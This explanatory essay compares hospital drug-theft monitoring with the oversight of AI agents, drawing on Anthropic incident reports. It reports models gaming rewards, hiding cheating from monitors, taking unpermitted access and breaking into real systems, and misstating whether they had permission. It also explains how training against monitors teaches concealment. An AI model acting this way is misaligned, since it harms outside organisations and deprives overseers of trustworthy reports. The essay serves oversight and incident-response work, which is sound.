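A person or agent can evade monitoring more easily after learning which attempts raise an alert. Reinforcement learning can supply that information automatically, for example when a developer trains a coding model on difficult tasks and gives it a score of zero whenever a monitor detects cheating.

| Behaviour | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
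|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheating that the monitor detects | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating that the monitor misses | 1 | 1 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the developer penalises cheating that the monitor detects, the model learns to avoid detectable cheating, but hidden cheating still scores better than honest work. Alerts become less frequent, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the cheating has stopped.

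A model can also learn to game a reward for good behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. It was also writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training tasks.

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning carries the same risk, because the model may stop mentioning a plan but still carry it out. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, a technical error exposed its reasoning to the software that calculated rewards. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference this made. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In sessions with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models.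 The error might have contributed to this increase, but it doesn't easily explain it, because it also affected the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Another Anthropic experiment shows more directly how much feedback helps a model evade a monitor. The company took examples of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every type of cheating often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe problem. The model then got up to ten rounds, with five versions in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Detection fell below that level for about 40% of the types. Anthropic considers the multi-round test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor, and the result is a good reason to continue that policy.

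An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, did even better after spending three weeks looking for ways past Anthropic's stored-log monitoring. The monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the employee's best strategy. It caught 14 of 15 attacks that AI models wrote, even though Anthropic varied how much the models knew about that strategy. Anthropic has kept the details secret, partly to keep them out of future training data, and acknowledges that its defences depend heavily on such secrecy. The secrecy resembles a hospital's undisclosed threshold. It would fail if someone deliberately put the details into a model's training data, which Anthropic considers very unlikely.

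Hospitals can unintentionally reveal similar information. When the pharmacy team at Mount Sinai Beth Israel emailed clinicians about every mismatch, honest staff could have learned to keep better records, but a thief could also have learned which entries attracted attention.

Anthropic tries to fix the problems its monitors find without training against the monitors. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff build a simple separate test that recreates it, then train the model on different material. For example, after Mythos Preview took permissions it shouldn't have during early internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. These tasks gave no reward for completing the underlying work, so the model gained nothing by hiding the misbehaviour. That would remove the score of 1 in the table above for cheating that the monitor misses.

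Some pressure towards concealment remains. Developers fix the problems their monitors find, so over several versions the remaining faults will tend to be those the monitors miss. thezvi similarly criticizes Anthropic's alignment tests, arguing that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage the measurement.

### Whether repetition gives an agent away

Even a weak monitor can catch someone who keeps stealing. If it detects each theft with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that it detects at least one of *k* thefts is

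1 − 0.95^*k*.

The chance that the hospital has caught the nurse is 5% after one theft, 51% after 14 and 95% after 60. A nurse who steals three times a week reaches 60 thefts in 20 weeks. Addiction makes it very hard to stop earlier, so the hospital will probably catch the nurse eventually, though on average only at the twentieth theft.

The calculation assumes that each theft has an independent chance of being detected, which random testing can provide. If a laboratory tests a random 5% of returned syringes, each tampered syringe has the same chance of being tested, however careful the thief was. A software monitor might also detect 5% of thefts, but only because it detects every theft by one careless method and none by any other. A nurse who uses another method could then steal 60 times, or 600, without an alert. So a 5% random test may be far more useful than a fixed rule with 5% sensitivity.

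An agent has no addiction and may act only once, in which case the chance of detection stays at 5%. Anthropic's reply is the argument described earlier, that a model would probably attack either never or at least twice. If it attacks with probability *p* at each of *n* independent opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Setting *p* = 1/*n*, the worst case for Anthropic's argument, gives the minimum chance of no attack or at least two:

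1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1).

Anthropic's April risk update leaves out the "1 −" at the start of the formula. As printed, the formula gives 44% for three opportunities and approaches 37% for many. Anthropic's stated percentages, over 55% and about 63%, match the correct formula, so the omission is only a misprint.

But the 63% includes the case in which nothing happens. With many opportunities and *p* = 1/*n*, the chances are:

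| Number of attacks | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two or more | 26% |

Once an attack has occurred, the "none" row no longer applies, and the chance of a second attack is 26/63, or about 42%. The chance is lower for a less aggressive model, at about 5% if the model averages a tenth of an attack over all its opportunities.

Repeated attacks therefore add little to the chance of detection in this case. If models average one attack each, a monitor that detects 5% of attacks would catch about 8% of the models that attack at all, and one that detects 58% would catch about 70%.

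Anthropic's argument is stronger when a model has many opportunities to attack. Copies of one version may work in millions of sessions, and together they can attack repeatedly, just as addiction leads a nurse to steal repeatedly. If the version had ten million good opportunities and attacked at one in 100,000, it would attack about 100 times, and even a monitor that detects only 5% of attacks would almost certainly catch at least one. But the attacks would be scattered across sessions, so the developer would have to treat a single confirmed case as evidence about every copy. And if only a few sessions have the access needed for a serious attack, opportunities may be rare even with many copies running.

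Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that alter the model or its instructions in a way that discourages later attacks. thezvi also objects that Anthropic already detects and tolerates milder misbehaviour, so unless a serious attack looked different, staff might dismiss the alert as another case of an agent being too eager to finish its task.

Anthropic relies on this argument only for harm that it can recover from. If an agent could do permanent damage in one act, such as publishing private data, catching it on the second attempt would be too late. The developer would have to block the first attempt or withhold the access that makes it possible.

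## Investigating an alert and acting on the result

An alert is a reason to look more closely, and most alerts turn out to have an innocent explanation. Until someone has checked, a thief may still be treating patients, or an agent may still be connected to somebody else's computers. Hospitals have a fairly standard routine for handling alerts, which Wolters Kluwer (2026) divides into discovery, an initial investigation of the data, an interview and a decision. AI developers have less practice, but Anthropic's 2026 search of its own logs is a detailed case for comparison.

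### From an alert to an interview

*Drug Diversion Prevention* (Dillon, 2014) describes how the Mayo Clinic sends every suspicion first to one coordinator. Staff can call the clinic's hotline anonymously at any hour. With a single coordinator, the clinic is more likely to notice that an unusual cabinet report and a colleague's tip concern the same nurse, and fewer people learn about a suspicion that may be wrong. ASHP tells hospitals to keep both the tip and the tipster's identity confidential.

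An investigator then audits the records. At the ten hospitals studied by Knight and colleagues, pharmacy departments did most of these audits, though most of the thefts happened in other departments. An audit took hours by hand, and investigators interviewed the clinician or a supervisor only if it turned up more evidence.

The audit should look for evidence that clears the nurse as well as evidence of theft. Suppose a monitor flags a nurse for late waste entries. If everyone on the ward enters waste late on nights with only two nurses, staffing is the likely cause. If the nurse also enters waste late on well-staffed nights, when colleagues enter theirs on time, staffing doesn't explain the delay, though the nurse may just be careless.

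If the doubts remain, Mayo's response team meets within 24 hours to choose between further monitoring, an interview and immediate intervention. The team includes the nurse's manager and someone from human resources. *Combating drug diversion* describes a case that shows why a team is useful. Several patients had unexplained problems, and some had surgery to find the cause. One member of staff had been opening the drug lock box unusually often, but that person was close to the investigators, and the case took a long time to work out. A friend of the suspect has less influence over a team drawn from pharmacy, nursing, human resources and security.

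The interview comes late because it reveals the investigation to the suspect. The Mayo Clinic has estimated that about 75% of its investigations closed with a confession. Most hospitals seem to confirm theft in a far smaller share of theirs. In a 2021 survey published by Wolters Kluwer, 48% of respondents said that at most a tenth of their investigations confirmed a theft, and only 13% said that more than half did. Hospitals may differ in what they count as an investigation. A hospital that opens one for every alert will confirm a smaller share than a hospital that counts only the cases that reach its response team.

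A confession is strong evidence, but people sometimes confess falsely under pressure, so an investigator should check the details against the records. A drug test is less conclusive than it seems. JD Supra's *Drugs, lies and videotape* points out that someone may steal drugs to sell or to give to a relative, and that the missing drugs may have been lost. A positive test also doesn't show where the drug came from.

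### Protecting patients before the facts are clear

A hospital has to protect patients before it finishes investigating. The American Hospital Association's *Drug Diversion* (2015) gives ten steps that an organisation of nurse executives recommends when staff suspect deliberate harm. The hospital should first help the patient and stop any continuing threat, then tell the risk manager and remove the suspected clinician from the unit. The full investigation is the sixth step. ASHP also wants hospitals to cut off a suspect's access to controlled drugs immediately and keep it cut off until the investigation reaches a decision.

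The case of Gary Hartman, a dental surgeon in Virginia, shows the danger of waiting to act. In 2016 federal drug agents searched his office and found marijuana and drug paraphernalia, and he tested positive for opioids and stimulants. According to *The opioid‐impaired provider*, nobody arrested him and the practice stayed open. Court and licensing documents describe him operating on patients while under the influence of drugs from 2014 to 2018.

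But a hospital that acts early will also act against honest staff. If it suspends access in every investigation and confirms theft in one out of ten, it suspends nine other people for every confirmed thief. Some of the nine may also have stolen drugs, but many will have done nothing wrong. Colleagues are likely to notice when a suspended person can no longer open the drug cabinet.

An accusation can even lead to a public arrest. *Employee health programs stepping up on drug diversion* reports that police arrested a nurse after hepatitis C infections at a hospital in Puyallup, Washington, then released the nurse without resolving the case. The release doesn't prove the nurse was innocent, but an innocent nurse would have been arrested just as publicly. One case can't show how often this happens or how it affects someone's career.

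A hospital should therefore accept weaker evidence for suspending access than for dismissing someone. It can restore access in a minute, but a suspension can also damage the nurse's reputation, which is hard to repair. The hospital can limit that damage by giving the nurse paid work away from controlled drugs, telling as few people as possible, and confirming in writing if the investigation clears them.

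### Reporting a theft and dealing with the thief

US hospitals must report any theft or significant loss of controlled drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) within one business day. ASHP advises notifying the DEA even if the hospital can't work out how much is missing. The Joint Commission's list of bodies to notify also includes state licensing boards, the police and, for tampering, criminal investigators at the Food and Drug Administration.

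The case of David Kwiatkowski, a radiology technician, shows what can happen when the next employer doesn't learn of a suspicion. In 2008, a few weeks after he started a temporary job at a Pittsburgh hospital, a co-worker accused him of taking a syringe, according to a news story reproduced in slides from RADARS System (2019). Other hospitals later employed him. His arrest in 2012 led to a hepatitis scare in eight states, and the CDC's list of outbreaks attributes 45 hepatitis C infections to him.

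The Pittsburgh accusation wasn't proof, and a hospital shouldn't end someone's career over an accusation alone. But an employer that lets a suspect leave before finishing its investigation never finds out whether it has anything to report. ASHP wants hospitals to decide in advance what they will do when someone leaves during an investigation, including when to tell the licensing board.

As early as 2002, Pharmacy Times complained that health facilities too often fire an addicted worker whom they catch stealing drugs, and probably give some other official reason. Employers may fear bad publicity or a lawsuit. The American Hospital Association says many withhold truthful references because a former employee might sue for defamation. In 2015, 38 states had laws protecting employers who gave honest references, but the other 12 and the District of Columbia did not. *10 Ways to Halt Drug Diversion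 by Healthcare Workers* (Clark, 2014) says that involving the police can help because it puts the case on record where later employers may find it.

Hospitals can punish a thief and still offer treatment. Keith Berge of the Mayo Clinic told Clark that the clinic dismisses staff who steal, then asks how it can help them, and sometimes extends their health benefits to cover treatment. ASHP also considers theft by someone with an addiction to be theft, but wants hospitals to provide a way to return to work through treatment and monitoring.

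A harsh policy may discourage colleagues from coming forward. Some hospitals told the American Hospital Association that staff shared more information when a programme aimed to help people recover, because they felt they were helping a colleague. *Workplace interventions for Finnish nurses*, a study of disciplinary decisions about substance use, found that more than half of the nurses already had a diagnosed substance use disorder. Those nurses already knew about treatment, so an employer would need to do more than give them a number to call for help.

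### Looking back for infected patients

If someone has tampered with injectable drugs, the hospital has to find out which patients the tampering exposed to infection. Tennessee's health department set up a team for this in 2019. *Tennessee's Drug Diversion Investigation Team* (Wren, Evans and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's first three years of cases. When a state board reports that it is investigating a licensed health worker for diverting injectable drugs, the team interviews the investigator and meets the hospital's diversion staff. It then considers how the worker probably stole the drugs and whether the worker has hepatitis B, hepatitis C or HIV.

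From 2020 to 2022, the team received reports of 49 workers. It recommended notifying and testing patients at seven facilities, but in two of those cases a later test of the worker made this unnecessary. Testing the worker can therefore spare many patients a frightening letter. Yet only five of the 34 facilities the team asked had a policy for testing a suspected worker for blood-borne infections.

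Hospitals need a worker's cooperation to test them for infections. Kim New, who used to run a hospital diversion programme in Tennessee, presented the consent forms for these tests together with the form for the drug test. In *Thousands of patients put at risk by outbreaks caused by drug diverters*, New says many workers agreed once they understood the reason and knew the results would be confidential.

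The team's main limitation is that it depends on the boards for its cases, so it can't look for infected patients if an employer dismisses a thief without reporting the theft. Wren and colleagues also recommend that facilities tell other employers when a former worker is not eligible for rehire, which would pass on a warning without repeating an unproved accusation.

Searching for infected patients can be justified even though it finds few infections, because patients who don't know they are infected can't get treatment. After a radiology technician at a Jacksonville hospital stole fentanyl and left contaminated syringes, investigators tested more than 3,000 patients and found that the technician had infected five, one of whom died. In Puyallup, the hospital contacted about 2,800 patients and found six infections that genetically matched the two that had started the investigation. *Trail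 of tears* reports more than 100 documented infections and nearly 30,000 potentially exposed patients nationally over about a decade, or roughly one infection for every 300 patients.

Hospitals should also look for the weakness that made a theft possible. ASHP recommends a root-cause review after any significant case. The Mayo Clinic did this on a large scale after a nurse tampered with fentanyl in 2008. It mapped how drugs moved through its hospitals and found 123 possible changes to its procedures.

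### Anthropic's search of its own logs

Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem on 21 July 2026. OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates of what followed.

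| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Began reviewing its transcripts and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | Identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Notified its testing partner and the affected organisations it could reach |
| 30 July | Published its account |
| August | Found a fourth incident |

The review covered 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. The instructions for each test wrongly told a model that it was offline, and asked it to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret.

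In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into real systems before recognising a company's name and stopping.

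Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Without the logs, these incidents might never have been discovered.

However, the AI agents Anthropic had used to gather the transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The missing set contained an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a conflicting network address. The model tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine.

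Anthropic could have found the gap by comparing a list of every test run with a list of every run searched and identifying the runs missing from the second. The same check reveals drug withdrawals that have no chart entry. It requires a complete list of runs that doesn't come from the search itself.

The wider scan that followed covered about 481 million transcripts and escalated 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic, the new search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and finding all four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 47%.

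### Rerunning an agent and questioning it

In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By September, it had decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that they behaved recklessly.

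Much of the new evidence came from reruns, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the log, changed one thing, and measured how often the model continued. The table shows some of the results. The percentages can be compared within a row but not between models, because Anthropic measured different actions for different models.

| Model | Change | Carried on without the change | Carried on with it |
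|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before it acted | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
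| Opus 4.7 | A message from the user prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 94.5% | 0% |

With the stronger signs, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment about as often as before. So a mistaken belief that the target was simulated can't fully explain its actions. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the data included an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the reruns.

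Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, and its behavior depended mainly on whether it had permission. Stating clearly which systems it was allowed to attack would probably have prevented much of the harm. The same fix might work less well for Mythos 5 in a long session, because a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns.

Reruns also cast doubt on the one apparently good result. In July, Anthropic found it somewhat encouraging that the internal research model chose to stop when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If its chance of stopping were the same and independent in each group of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its reasoning carried over from one group to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to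 the truth.

Investigators can also interview an agent, as a hospital interviews a nurse, by pausing a copy partway through the log and asking it a question. Asking hundreds of copies the same question shows how unstable the answers are. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to access the real company. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

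That concession is much weaker evidence than a nurse's confession. A nurse who confesses may lose a job and a licence, and so has a strong reason not to confess falsely, whereas a model loses nothing by agreeing with a question that implies it did something wrong. A model's promises are also unreliable. The internal research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not act against a real target, but in 210 of those 225 it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

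Anthropic still says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. These results make that ranking hard to accept for explaining motives. The reruns are better evidence of what would have stopped a model, but another model had to simulate the responses from outside systems, and each rerun began after the original model had already chosen its course. Anthropic also used AI models to classify most of the results and couldn't check all of them by hand.

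### How fast to tell the people affected

Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and began notifying the organisations the following Monday. That would meet the one-business-day standard that US hospitals follow for drug theft. But the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't penalise a developer for looking late.

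The difference mattered in Philadelphia, where Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions its models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The police had marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

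Anthropic described the overall impact of these actions as minimal, and a tip in a spam folder probably did little harm. But the company couldn't have known that from its own logs, which would show that the model sent the tip but not what detectives did with it. If the detectives had taken the tip seriously, it could have wasted their time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. A developer should therefore tell the recipient about an incident even when it looks trivial, and publish how long it took to discover the incident and how long it took to notify the people affected.

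### A workflow for agent incidents

A developer can adapt the hospital routine to agents. The steps below will overlap, and the first notification in particular should go out before the reruns are finished.

1. Preserve the logs. Someone should copy the action log and the relevant outside records to storage that the agent can't change, and suspend any automatic deletion. The copy should include the exact model version, instructions and tool settings, because a rerun with a different version may behave differently.

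2. Contain the agent. This means pausing the session and any agents it started, revoking their credentials and closing the route they used. Other sessions with the same settings may need to stop too. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations before it had confirmed a single incident, which cost it some testing time but removed the risk of a further break-in during the review.

3. Reconstruct what happened. The investigators should build a timeline from records the agent did not write, and only then read its explanation. Anthropic's own monitor had accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated, and a person can make the same mistake. They should also test innocent explanations, such as a user's permission or a program that connects to the internet automatically. At least one investigator should come from outside the team that built the agent.

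4. Rerun the session. Each rerun should change one thing and take place in an isolated environment, and there should be enough of them to detect rare behaviour. If a model stops 5.5% of the time, 20 reruns have about a one in three chance of never showing it stop.

5. Search for similar cases. The search should start from a complete list of runs and look for the conditions that made the incident possible, such as an open connection, as well as for the same behaviour. It should cover other versions of the model and other customers who use the same settings. Planting known examples among the transcripts would give a better estimate of what the search misses than finding the original incident again.

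6. Notify the people affected. They need to know what the agent accessed or changed, when it did so, and how to check for damage. The developer should separate what the records establish from what it merely suspects, and leave out claims about the model's beliefs until it has tested them. In July, Anthropic was right to notify people quickly, but it didn't need to explain the models' motives to do so.

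7. Repair the cause. Anthropic's incidents point to some simple repairs, such as checking that a test is really offline, stating which targets are allowed, and giving the agent a working way to give up. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a way to end the task without a penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone down. Repairing the model itself is harder. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which in this test was true, so the rates could be lower in real use.

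8. Feed the verdict back to the monitor. Each case should go on file as confirmed, cleared or unresolved, with the evidence for the decision, and the developer should run its monitors over every confirmed case to see which would have caught it. When Anthropic did this, it found that the classifier in Claude Code would have blocked more than half of the actions of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The classifier's instructions told it not to block intended hacking exercises, and the model's attack looked like one. The developer could narrow that exception, then test the new version on cleared cases as well, to see how many legitimate exercises it would now interrupt.
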